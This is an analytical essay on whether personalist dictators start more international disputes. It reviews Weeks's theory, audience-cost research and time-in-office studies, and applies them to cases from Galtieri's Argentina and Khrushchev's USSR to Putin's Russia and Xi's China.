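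However, noise in the measures can't easily explain both results. Their correlation within regimes is only 0.21, so if they were equally noisy, Weeks's coefficient of 1.12 would imply a true coefficient of about 5.3, or an odds ratio of around 200, which is far too large to be plausible. If her index were perfectly accurate, only about 4 percent of the yearly score's variation within regimes would be real, which is hard to believe when its questions are so similar to hers.

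More probably, the two measures pick up different events. A measure that changes mainly when a new leader takes over compares Stalin with Khrushchev, or Mao with Deng Xiaoping, so it captures a change of person as well as a change in the checks on him. A score that also rises and falls during one man's rule comes closer to isolating the effect of the checks. If so, part of Weeks's figure of 1.12 reflects the kind of men who become personalist rulers. The extra caution after such a ruler leaves may then be due as much to his successor's temperament as to the colleagues who constrain the successor.

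China's behavior before and after Mao's death fits this explanation fairly well. Under Mao, it entered the Korean War, shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, attacked India in 1962 and ambushed a Soviet patrol in 1969. Under the more collective leadership that followed, it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and clashed with it through the 1980s, but it has fought no war since. Changes in Mao's power during his rule support the explanation less clearly, because he attacked India when he had stepped back from daily government after the famine.

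In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi at first shared power with a council of twelve officers. Several of them plotted against him in 1975, and afterwards only five members remained. His larger foreign ventures came later, including the troops he sent to help Idi Amin in 1979 and the long war in Chad. But Libya had already occupied the disputed strip of northern Chad in 1973, while the council still existed. After his defeat in Chad in 1987, he attempted far less abroad, although nobody at home had gained the power to stop him. In a comparison of Libya over time, those quieter years would count against the theory that rulers become more aggressive as they gain personal power.

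Weeks's classification leaves out a regime's first years. These should be among the most informative, because a new ruler often gains power fastest then, but adding them also brings in more rival explanations.

### Pairs that never fight

A within-pair model of this kind drops every pair in which the first state never started a dispute. To see why, take a pair with exactly one dispute in 20 years, ten of them under a personalist ruler. The model asks how likely the dispute was to fall in the personalist years. If r is the odds ratio and disputes are rare, the answer is roughly

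10r / (10r + 10)

This is 50 percent when r is 1 and 75 percent when r is 3, so the timing of the dispute is evidence about r. A pair with no disputes has no such timing, so it doesn't affect the model's estimate of r.

If the model's assumptions hold, dropping these pairs doesn't bias the odds ratio. But the estimate then comes from a small, conflict-prone part of the world, where a few long rivalries can dominate. The analysis leaves out a ruler who gained total power and never threatened his neighbours, which is just the kind of ruler sceptics of the theory have in mind. The model also can't be used to estimate how large the risk is, because it doesn't estimate each pair's baseline risk.

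### War as a cause of personal power

Causation may also run the other way, because conflict can help a leader gain power. Kim Il Sung's North Korea is a possible example. In *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, Song and Wright write that Kim first took control away from the military and then curbed the ruling party. He could do this because the early regime was split into factions and had more than one foreign backer. The Korean War also gave him opportunities. He blamed rivals for its failures and, in the year it ended, purged Pak Hon-yong, the leader of the southern communists.

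Reverse causation usually makes personal power look more dangerous than it is. Using personal-power scores from before a dispute doesn't help if a ruler gathers power because he expects a war.

In North Korea, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Kim invaded the South in 1950, before he had full control, and by the time he had it, American troops were defending the South. Comparing earlier and later years of his rule would therefore place the country's one great gamble in the period when he had less personal power. Counting smaller disputes would partly correct this, since in 1968, when he had full control, his regime sent commandos to kill South Korea's president and seized an American intelligence ship.

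*The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil conflict is a temporary shock that changes what a dictator's elites want and are able to do, which lets him personalize the regime. This is not direct evidence that wars between states have the same effect, but civil wars often draw in neighbours who shelter rebels or pursue them across the border. A civil war could therefore raise both a ruler's personalism score and the number of disputes his country starts, even if his new power did not cause any of those disputes.

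A foreign threat could also lead a ruler both to consolidate power and to attack. Iran's revolution succeeded in February 1979, five months before Saddam's purge. Revolutionary Iran called on Iraq's Shia majority to rise, which gave Saddam a reason to want full control of the party and a reason to invade. The timing of the purge and the invasion fits Weeks's theory only slightly better than it fits the possibility that the Iranian threat led to both.

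### Weak targets and uncertain first moves

Counting disputes can also miss a change in how much risk a ruler accepts, because states choose whom to challenge. Suppose a leader has five neighbours and would have an 80, 75, 60, 50 or 30 percent chance of beating them. While his colleagues can remove him, he fights only if his chance is at least 70 percent, so he has two possible targets. Once they can't, he accepts a 40 percent chance, which gives him four. But if the purges that freed him also weaken his army and cut every chance by 25 points, only two targets remain, at 55 and 50 percent. He is willing to start as many wars as before, but at much worse odds.

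The usual control for military strength wouldn't reveal this, because it measures things like troop numbers and spending, not the quality of officers. Fear can also hide aggression, because if a neighbour gives way before the ruler makes a threat, there is no dispute to record.

Judging which side started a dispute adds more error. Most historians date the Iran–Iraq War from Iraq's invasion on 22 September 1980, but Iraq's government dated it from Iranian shelling on 4 September. If a personalist regime started 70 percent of its disputes with a neighbour, and coders named the wrong initiator in one case out of five, they would record it as starting only 62 percent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The ratio of disputes it started to disputes its neighbour started would fall from 2.3 to 1.6.

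Researchers are still revising the underlying list of disputes. Gibler and Miller (2023) started from the Correlates of War disputes and built a new data set of militarized confrontations from 1816 to 2014, with minimum and maximum estimates of deaths. Retesting on these data could show whether the results depend on the older coding. Any one pair has so few disputes that recoding a handful could change the results.

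### Longer time in office

The yearly personalism score ends in 2010 and Weeks's analysis ends in 1999. Some newer work instead uses time in office, which researchers know for almost every leader. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) followed 3,206 leaders in 178 countries month by month from 1840 to 2014. They expected autocrats to start more disputes as they settled into office. In their theory, a new ruler doesn't yet know whom he can trust, but over time he replaces the supporters he dislikes. Those who remain expect to keep their privileges, so they stand by him even if a dispute goes badly.

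The table gives the odds of each event in non-democracies relative to a leader's first days in office, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's main model.

| Event | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dispute | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Starting a dispute that turns violent | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Being the target of a dispute | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.93 |

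Democratic leaders begin with a similar risk, but their odds of starting a dispute fall by about a quarter over ten years. A ruler controls his own threats much more than he controls other people's, which makes the last row of the table useful. If autocrats started more disputes because their surroundings grew more hostile, other states would probably target them more often too, and there is hardly any sign of that.

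Valenzuela Correa and Smith conclude that autocrats become more likely to start disputes the longer they stay in power. Their coefficients support this only for about the first decade. The estimated odds peak after roughly 11 years and then decline, but their charts stop at year ten and so don't show the decline. Bak (2020), in *Autocratic political cycle and international conflict*, found a similar curve for international crises, with a significant rise in an autocrat's early years and a moderate decline later. He links this pattern to autocrats struggling for power, then consolidating it, and finally losing it as a succession approaches.

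The rise also appears when each country is compared with itself over time. The monthly risk of starting a dispute goes up by about 0.3 percentage points over the first eight years, then returns to its starting level by about year 18. That increase is substantial, since the predicted risks lie between 0.5 and 2.5 percent. The model predicts the probability directly instead of the odds, so it keeps peaceful countries in the analysis. This result is the best recent evidence that something about an autocrat's growing security makes him more willing to use force.

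But time in office is a poor measure of personal power. The study counts every country scoring 7 or below on Polity's scale from −10 to 10 as a non-democracy, which includes party regimes and countries with partly free elections. Leonid Brezhnev's colleagues, for example, could still have removed him after ten years. Leaders who last ten years also differ from those who lose office sooner. Suppose half of new rulers start a dispute in 10 percent of years and the other half in 20 percent. If 40 percent of the cautious rulers and 80 percent of the aggressive ones last a decade, the average rate rises from 15 percent among new rulers to 16.7 percent among those who last, without any ruler changing his behaviour.

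Age also complicates the comparison. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* found that the relative risk of conflict declines with a leader's age in personalist regimes. If so, a ruler's growing security and his growing age may have opposite effects on that risk, and following him from year to year can't separate them.

### Security can work both ways

The formal model behind the study suggests another reason why a test like Wright's could find little. A dispute makes a leader's fortunes more variable, because it can end in triumph or disaster. Let a be the leader's cushion of support, σ the size of ordinary ups and downs, and γ the extra uncertainty that a dispute brings. If supporters expect the same average benefit either way, his chance of staying in office is

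Φ(a / σ) without a dispute and Φ(a / √(σ² + γ²)) with one

where Φ converts a score into a probability on the bell curve. The table sets σ and γ to 1.

| Leader's cushion | Survives without a dispute | Survives with a dispute | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (in serious trouble) | 31% | 36% | +5 points |
| 1 (fairly safe) | 84% | 76% | −8 points |
| 3 (very safe) | 99.9% | 98.3% | −1.6 points |

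The logic of diversionary conflict is that a leader in serious trouble gains from a dispute. Powell argues that a dictator needs to impress the people who could carry out a coup, rather than voters. A fairly safe leader has the most to lose from a dispute, while a very safe one can do almost as he likes.

A ruler who gathers power may therefore become more cautious before he becomes more reckless. Wright's single coefficient can only describe a steady rise or fall in the log-odds across the whole scale. If the risk falls and then rises, that coefficient can be near zero even though personal power matters a great deal at both ends. A model that lets the effect differ between low and high scores would test this, although there would be few rulers at each stage.

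### What later data and deaths in office could add

Extending Wright's test to 2010 would add 11 years to the 54 in Weeks's analysis. The added years would cover Vladimir Putin's early rule and the 2008 war in Georgia, but they would make the estimate only slightly more precise. If information grew in proportion to the number of years, the standard error would fall from 0.34 to 0.31. The data would still exclude Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

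Another approach is to study changes in leadership that are unrelated to foreign policy. *Leader age and international conflict* does this with a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, in this case narrow election wins and narrow losses. It finds that individual leaders play an important role in international politics. But its sample consists of democracies, and few dictators allow honest, close elections. It also studies the effect of who the leader is and doesn't address how much his colleagues can restrain him.

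The nearest equivalent for dictatorships is a natural death in office. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors decided to seek an end to the Korean War, which reached an armistice in July. They also dropped Soviet territorial claims on Turkey. But China invaded Vietnam less than three years after Mao died in 1976.

*When Dictators Die* finds that a dictator's death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely leads to a new regime. Researchers can therefore compare a country's behavior before and after the death while the political system stays roughly constant. But they can't separate the effect of power from that of personality, because the successor is a different person and usually starts with less control. Cases also accumulate slowly, since only 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older by the article's count.

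Suppose researchers had 30 such deaths, with five years of data before and after each, and the true yearly chance of starting a dispute fell from 20 to 15 percent. They would expect new disputes in 30 of the 150 years before the deaths and in 22 or 23 of the 150 years after. They would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

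## Whether insiders in other autocracies restrain their leaders

One explanation for why personalist rulers start more disputes is that party officials and officers restrain leaders in other autocracies. If they don't, machines must start fewer disputes than bosses for some other reason, such as the kind of person each system promotes. Much of the research on this question concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down.

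### Why a costly bluff is easier to believe

In a crisis, each government has a reason to exaggerate how far it will go, so its opponent has grounds to doubt its threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed a solution. He modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

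Suppose a leader wants an island. Giving it up quietly would leave him no worse off, while a war would leave him 4 points worse off, so any threat he makes is a bluff. Now suppose people at home would punish him by 6 points for retreating from a public threat. Once he has made one, he prefers war (−4) to retreat (−6), and an opponent who understands this has a reason to give way.

The risk of punishment also discourages bluffing. If half of all leaders would really fight for the island and bluffing is never punished, every leader makes a threat, and the opponent still sees a 50 percent chance of war. If fear of punishment deters three-quarters of the bluffers, then out of every 100 leaders, 50 sincere ones and only 12.5 bluffers make threats. The opponent should then see an 80 percent chance that a threat is sincere.

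In *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg points out that audience costs could either prevent wars or cause them. They help an opponent recognise a serious threat, but they also tempt leaders to commit themselves publicly in the hope that the other side will yield. If both sides do this, neither can retreat.

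Many scholars assumed that democracies have the highest audience costs because voters can remove their leaders. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) notes that Fearon's model does not include types of government, and that Fearon offered the link with democracy only as a plausible working hypothesis.

### Weeks's three conditions

In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that most autocrats can face audience costs too, under three conditions. People at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think worse of a leader who backs down from a threat than of one who never made it, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

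The first condition is the hardest to meet in a dictatorship. An official who wants to remove the leader is safe only if enough colleagues join him, and he can't find out whether they will without revealing his own view. He may be killed for asking if the leader controls the secret police, but officials can talk to each other if a committee controls them. Officials also need to expect to keep their jobs after the leader is removed, which the relatives and protégés around a personalist ruler can't count on.

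Weeks saw no reason why a politburo would mind a failed bluff less than voters do, since bluffing and failing damages the country's reputation and makes the leader look incompetent. Foreigners need to know only that the politburo could dismiss the leader, not what it thinks, and they can often tell this from how his predecessors lost office.

Weeks couldn't observe audience costs directly, because leaders who fear them try not to get caught bluffing. So she looked at how often the target of a militarized dispute responded by threatening, displaying or using force. If a state's threats are believable, its targets should resist less often. Her analysis covered disputes from 1946 to 1999 and accounted for relative strength, distance, alliances and the issue at stake. The table gives her estimates for a dispute over another government's policy.

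| State that started the dispute | Chance that the target responded with force |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Targets were about 1.8 times as likely to resist a personalist regime as a democracy or a single-party regime. The gap between personalist regimes and stable democracies was statistically significant, but the gap between military regimes and democracies was not. Removing countries with many disputes, such as Iraq, Syria, North Korea and the Soviet Union, didn't change the main results. A country's democracy rating also didn't explain the differences among autocracies, which suggests that personalist regimes are not simply the least democratic ones.

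### What a forceful response measures

A target can respond with force because it doubts a threat or because it believes it. For example, a government that expects an invasion will probably move troops to the border. The rate of forceful responses is therefore an uncertain measure of how credible threats are.

Many disputes also contain no threat for a leader to back down from. For example, a government whose patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler may have demanded nothing. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, who found that such disputes dominate the data sets used in the best-known studies of democratic credibility. Downes and Sechser later built a list of explicit military demands and found that those made by democracies succeeded no more often than those made by other governments. That fits Weeks's view that democracies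 have no special advantage, but it doesn't show whether personalist rulers do worse than ruling parties when they make a real threat.

Weeks's category for stable non-democracies that Geddes had not classified illustrates the problem. It included Iran after 1979, South Africa under apartheid and post-Soviet Russia. Before any adjustment, targets resisted this group less often than any other. Iran accounted for 67 of the group's 205 disputes. Such a mixed group is unlikely to have made unusually credible threats, and the low rate may reflect the kinds of incidents its members were involved in.

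Personalist rulers may also meet more resistance because they demand more. Suppose targets resist 20 percent of demands on minor matters and 60 percent of demands on vital ones, whoever makes them. If 80 percent of party leaders' demands are minor, they meet resistance in 28 percent of disputes. If only 30 percent of personalist rulers' demands are minor, they meet resistance in 48 percent. These invented figures nearly reproduce Weeks's results without any difference in credibility. She controlled for the type of issue, but one territorial dispute can matter far more to the countries involved than another. If this explanation is right, her data would still support the view that personalist rulers pick riskier fights, but for a reason unrelated to audience costs.

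Weeks considered whether targets instead resist personalist regimes because those regimes have weak armies or because sending troops abroad would expose the ruler to a revolt. She replied that a state's measured share of military power did not predict how targets responded. But that measure misses the damage that coup prevention does to an army, which a well-informed target would notice.

### How often leaders commit themselves

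Snyder and Borghard found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters care more about whether a policy works than about whether the leader kept his word, and they care about national honour even when he has made no threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

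The evidence from American policy in Vietnam is similar. Presidents Kennedy and Nixon publicly promised to defend South Vietnam. Trachtenberg argues that Kennedy did not feel bound to do whatever it took to prevent its defeat, and Bronwyn Lewis argues in the same forum that Nixon wanted only a decent interval before its collapse.

Slantchev thinks Trachtenberg's wider case against the theory is inconsistent. Trachtenberg had argued in an earlier article that leaders avoid clear threats to keep their freedom of action, and that opponents ignore such threats anyway. But leaders would need to avoid clear threats only if they would be punished for backing down, and in that case opponents would be foolish to ignore the threats. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of the critics' doubts about audience costs but consider historical case studies much less effective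 at detecting them than Trachtenberg believes. Leaders should be most careful to avoid audience costs where those costs are highest, so the theory predicts that historians will find no punished bluffs.

This reply explains why one kind of evidence doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support the theory either. Survey experiments avoid the problem because researchers can invent a threat that the leader fails to carry out. In American surveys, people disapprove more of a president who threatens force and then does nothing than of one who stays out from the start. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens also disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat. But those citizens approved of vague tough talk with no action behind it, so a government can talk tough without losing public approval if it avoids explicit threats.

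Such surveys can't show what a politburo would do. Politburo members see secret reports and know why the leader retreated, so they have less need than voters to judge him by whether he kept his word. If even voters care mainly about results, insiders probably do too.

### Nationalist protest in China

Protesters can also constrain an autocrat. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that anti-foreign protests are risky for an authoritarian government because they can turn against it and are hard to suppress. A government that allows them shows that it would find concessions dangerous, while one that stops them early shows that it wants room to compromise.

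Weiss compares two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The Chinese government allowed large protests, and crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and the Chinese pilot died. This time the government prevented protests, and it released the American crew after 11 days. Weiss finds that China's handling of protest affected American officials' views of how determined China was.

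This kind of signal doesn't depend on insiders who can dismiss the leader. A personalist ruler who fears crowds could use it too, so it can't explain why his threats would be less believable than a ruling party's. Protests are also a poor restraint, since the protesters usually want the government to be tougher.

### The Argentine junta

Argentina's military regime met Weeks's conditions better than most. In 1981 senior officers pushed out President Roberto Viola after less than nine months, and foreign newspapers reported on the rivalries within the junta. If insiders restrain leaders, they should have had a good chance of restraining Viola's successor, Leopoldo Galtieri, before he invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982.

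Some of the officers around Argentina's president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, wanted to invade the Falklands in 1982 more than he did. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, had long hoped to take the islands, and his support had helped Galtieri become president. The three service commanders made the decision together. The junta had also overruled a more cautious president in December 1978, when Jorge Videla favoured mediation by the Pope in a dispute with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. Argentine forces were preparing to attack when a new offer from the Vatican allowed the junta to back down.

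After the landing, Galtieri's fellow officers also made it hard for him to retreat. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to mediate and later wrote that every decision seemed to need the consent of the senior commanders of all three services. By his account, Galtieri told him he would not last a week if he withdrew both his troops and his administrators from the islands. The risk of losing power for backing down is close to the audience cost Fearon describes, but it did not persuade the British government to concede. Margaret Thatcher had sent a fleet and would also have found it very hard to back down.

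Argentina surrendered on 14 June, and the army removed Galtieri within days. In 1986 a military court sentenced all three commanders to prison for their conduct of the war. The officers punished failure quickly, but they had pushed for the decision that led to it, which Weeks's theory allows for. The case shows that insiders can hold an autocrat accountable without restraining him.

Galtieri's fear of his colleagues might still have stopped him if he had expected to lose, but he didn't expect Britain to fight for the islands. The threat of removal after a defeat does little to deter a leader who thinks defeat is very unlikely, and the other commanders made the same mistake.

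### The removal of Khrushchev

Nikita Khrushchev answered to civilian officials, so his career is a better test of whether a ruling party restrains its leader. He also made the kind of threat that Fearon's theory is about. In November 1958 he gave the United States, Britain and France six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. In June 1961 he set another deadline, for the end of that year, and dropped it in October. By then his East German allies had built the Berlin Wall, which he could present as a gain from the crisis. His colleagues did not remove him after either retreat.

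The decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba shows how little the Soviet party leadership could restrain Khrushchev. He proposed the plan to them in May 1962. Anastas Mikoyan, one of the most senior members, had doubts, but the leadership approved it unanimously. Many members owed their promotion to Khrushchev. They could still remove him if enough of them agreed, but that didn't make any one of them eager to oppose him.

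President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, and within a week Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles there. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The danger of nuclear war is enough to explain Khrushchev's retreat, even if his colleagues put no pressure on him.

Senior Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis. They first secured the support of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force under his personal control to warn him. Weeks expects insiders to act against a leader when they can keep their posts afterwards, as nearly all the top Soviet officials did.

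It is hard to judge how far the Cuban missile crisis contributed to Khrushchev's removal. An indictment prepared for the meeting attacked his gambles over Berlin and Cuba, but his critics complained at least as much about poor harvests, his constant reorganisations of the party and his contempt for colleagues. If Cuba had been their main reason, they would probably not have waited two years, though they may still have remembered it as other complaints accumulated. They let him retire on a pension, a much milder fate than that of many fallen dictators.

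Khrushchev's removal may have done more to restrain his successors. Leonid Brezhnev had helped to organise it and knew how easily it could happen again. He issued no ultimatums like Khrushchev's over Berlin, though he also had less reason to bluff as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew.

### Punishment for failure without credible threats

Weeks's 2008 article concerns audience costs, the punishment a leader faces for backing down. Her later work on war relies instead on punishment for a costly or unsuccessful war. Once a crisis has begun, the first gives a leader a reason to stand firm, while the second gives him a reason to avoid fighting.

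Suppose a leader has made a threat and has an even chance of winning if he fights. Victory is worth 10 to him and defeat costs him 10, so on average he gains nothing from war. If insiders would also punish defeat by removing him, at a further cost of 8, war is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 18 = −4

and he retreats, provided that retreat is free. If they would also punish retreat by 6, he fights. The officers around Galtieri made both defeat and retreat dangerous for him, while Khrushchev's colleagues let him abandon two ultimatums.

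Audience costs may also reduce conflict by deterring other states. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates them for each country and finds that higher costs make a state more willing to start disputes but discourage other states from starting disputes with it. The second effect is larger, so raising audience costs everywhere would reduce conflict overall. But the first effect implies that strong insiders would make their own leader more aggressive, which is the opposite of what Weeks found for machines. Audience costs, even if real, are therefore a poor explanation for the difference between bosses and machines.

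The critics' evidence weakens the claim that insiders restrain leaders less. If audiences mostly ignore broken threats and judge leaders by results, a leader can back away from a dangerous crisis without much penalty but still has reason to fear a disastrous war. Weeks's argument in *Dictators at War and Peace* relies on that fear, and her data on leaders who lost wars fit that argument whether or not anyone believes an autocrat's threats.

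For this fear to prevent a war, the insiders must dislike the risk, the leader must see a real chance of failure, and failure must make his removal more likely. The first two conditions were missing in Galtieri's case. In Khrushchev's, the link between failure and removal was loose and slow. Neither case clearly shows colleagues stopping a leader from taking a gamble he wanted to take. Such restraint is hard to observe even where it is common, because a leader who expects his colleagues to object may never propose the plan, leaving no dispute in the data.

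## What the theory predicts for Russia and China

The main data sets on personalist rule end before Xi Jinping took power and before Vladimir Putin's largest wars. Nobody could have fitted the theory to what the two men did later, so Russia and China offer a fair but very small test. If the theory is right, each country should take more risks with force as its ruler escapes his colleagues' control, and the ruler should usually stay in power when those risks end in failure.

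### How Putin gained personal power

In *Dynamics of regime personalisation and patron-client networks in Russia, 1999–2014*, Baturo and Elkink (2016) measured Putin's power by comparing his clients' influence on policy with that of other patrons' clients, using a survey of experts who rated each leading figure. By this measure, Russia was already personalist in 2004 and strongly so from 2006. Their later book, *The New Kremlinology*, also looked at formal institutions, the media and Putin's hold on office. According to the description on AbeBooks, it found that Russia had gradually acquired many, but not all, features of a personalist regime. For example, Putin had no full personality cult.

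Putin ended the direct election of regional governors in 2004 and created a National Guard under his former bodyguard in 2016. A vote in July 2020 approved constitutional amendments that let him rule until 2036 (Bederke 2020, *The Rise of Personalism in Russia*). But *Institutionalizing Personalism* finds that many of the amendments only formalized powers the presidency had already acquired, so dating his rise to 2020 would be too late.

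*Personalist Autocracy on the Rise* (Grundholm and Finzel, 2020) reports that V-Dem's presidentialism index for Russia had climbed since the Soviet collapse and was approaching its maximum. That index mostly reflects weak courts and a weak legislature, and it was already rising under Boris Yeltsin. More relevantly, Grundholm and Finzel also thought it highly improbable that other members of the elite could unseat Putin, or would even dare to try.

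New Kontinent's *Predicting the Collapse of His Regime Is Wishful Thinking* argues that Russia became a true personalist dictatorship much later, only after it invaded Ukraine. If so, the war produced Putin's personal power, and the case would count against the theory. The disagreement is probably about how much power a leader must hold before a regime counts as personalist. Putin was dominant enough by 2022 for the theory to apply, and the war then removed many of the remaining limits on his power.

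By Baturo and Elkink's dates, events happened in the order the theory predicts. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014, began bombing in Syria in 2015 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Georgian war is a doubtful example, because a European Union inquiry concluded that Georgia had started it by shelling the city of Tskhinvali.

Oil complicates the comparison with Russia's quieter 1990s. In Good Authority, Weeks and Jeff Colgan report that major oil exporters are about 50 percent more prone to conflict than other states. Oil money can buy off opponents, pay for an army and soften the effect of sanctions. The average oil price roughly quadrupled between 2002 and 2008, as Putin was taking control, so it is hard to separate the effect of his power from the effect of the money using Russia's history alone.

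### The decision of February 2022

On 21 February 2022, Putin convened Russia's Security Council in front of television cameras. He asked its members in turn whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly. Everyone agreed, and Putin signed the decrees that evening. The full invasion began three days later. Putin had not asked the council about it on camera, and several senior officials reportedly learned of it only hours beforehand.

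The Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, contrasts this with the Soviet decision to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968, which followed many meetings and collective discussions. The comparison supports the claim that personal rule changes how a government decides. It gives much less support to the claim that colleagues prevent wars, since the Soviet committee also chose to invade. The committee did choose a safer target, however, because the Czechoslovak army had orders not to resist.

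Weeks and Colgan explain the invasion of Ukraine by the theory's usual factors, which are weak checks on the leader, his faith in force and subordinates who flatter him. A scholar of personalist rule, interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania, adds that corruption was also a source of error, because generals had been stealing money and overstating the number of trained troops, and Putin did not know by how much.

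*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A ruler who represses his opponents is less likely to fall but has more to lose if he does, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. The model could explain why these errors grow with time in office. Collective leaderships can also make disastrous misjudgements, and one of the paper's examples is Japan's collective decision to attack the United States in 1941.

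Three other explanations compete with the personalist one, and each fits some of the facts.

Security fears may have made Ukraine seem important to Putin, but they don't explain the timing or scale of his invasion well. Ukraine had no prospect of joining NATO soon, so the danger was not pressing. If Putin invaded because he feared NATO, an offer of neutrality should have appealed to him, but Reuters later reported that he rejected a provisional deal, negotiated by his aide Dmitry Kozak, to keep Ukraine out of the alliance. The Kremlin denied this. Putin also did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, which more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia.

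Ideology is a better explanation. In July 2021, Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. An essay on Brewminate argues that Putin's ideas were a direct cause of the invasion and that a growing personalist dictatorship enabled him to act on them. The ideological and personalist explanations conflict only if a collective leadership in Moscow would have held the same beliefs strongly enough to take the same risk.

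Bad intelligence explains the original plan. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *From pragmatism to dictatorship* (2022) argues that Putin wanted a quick, victorious war on the model of Crimea, which would carry him to the 2024 election. Frightened subordinates can't be the whole reason for his optimism, because American officials, who had no reason to flatter him, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. False reports also can't explain why he kept fighting after his army retreated from Kyiv in spring 2022. By September he knew enough about the war's difficulties to call up 300,000 reservists.

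There is therefore good evidence that personal rule shaped the secrecy and poor planning, but weaker evidence that insiders with real power would have stopped the invasion. Kozak's reported deal is the best sign that at least one insider preferred another course.

### Nearly five years of war

As with Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait, Putin's persistence in Ukraine is more revealing than his decision to invade. A ruling committee could also have expected a three-day war, but it would then have had years to replace the leader who promised one.

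By late 2026, more than a million Russians had been killed or wounded in the war, by Western estimates. Putin said on 9 May that he thought the war was coming to an end. Six months later, the front line had hardly moved, and Russia had lost more territory than it gained in both September and October (Cole 2026, *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted*). Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a large prisoner exchange but no political agreement, because Russia still demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the parts of the Donbas that Ukraine still held. According to Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026, *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*), the Russian negotiators claimed to have no mandate even to discuss halting strikes on Ukraine's power grid.

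In the last week of November, Russia recorded its sixth consecutive weekly net loss of territory (Jomini of the West, 2026, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*). American, European and Ukrainian officials were preparing for another round of talks in early December (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). The American secretary of state doubted that Russia was serious about them (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

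Putin's survival fits Weeks's prediction, but fighting a failing war still put him at personal risk. The most serious challenge to him came from a force he had allowed to grow outside the regular army. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column toward Moscow, then called it back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

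Governments that aren't personalist also persist in long wars. The Soviet party leadership fought in Afghanistan for nine years, and American presidents of both parties fought there for twenty. Russia is unusual in persisting after losing many times more soldiers in Ukraine than the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan.

### How far China has changed under Xi

In 2012, the year Xi took power, Weeks called China the "quintessential" machine, meaning a civilian autocracy whose elites can check the leader. She expected it to be cautious. The table applies her eight questions to China in 2010 and in 2026. The answers are illustrative and are not her own coding.

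| Question, shortened | 2010 | 2026 | Main evidence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on the leader's favour? | No | Yes | Xi's loyalists fill the party's top committee |
| Is the politburo a rubber stamp? | No | Disputed | Its debates are secret |
| Does the leader control the security forces? | No | Yes | Xi dominates the military commission, which also commands the armed police |
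| Does he choose most of the politburo? | No | Yes | He reportedly vetted the 2022 leadership himself |
| Is the heir from his family or clan? | No | No | He has no heir apparent |
| Has he disrupted the military hierarchy? | No | Yes | He has removed most of the high command |
| Has he jailed dissenting officers? | No | Disputed | The charges mix corruption with disloyalty |
| Are officers shut out of most decisions? | Yes | Yes | The party has long kept them out of civilian policy |
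| **Score** | **0.125** | **0.625 to 0.875** | |

China has crossed Weeks's cutoff of 0.5 even if the answer to both disputed questions is no. Under her method it therefore no longer counts as a machine, and the theory no longer predicts caution.

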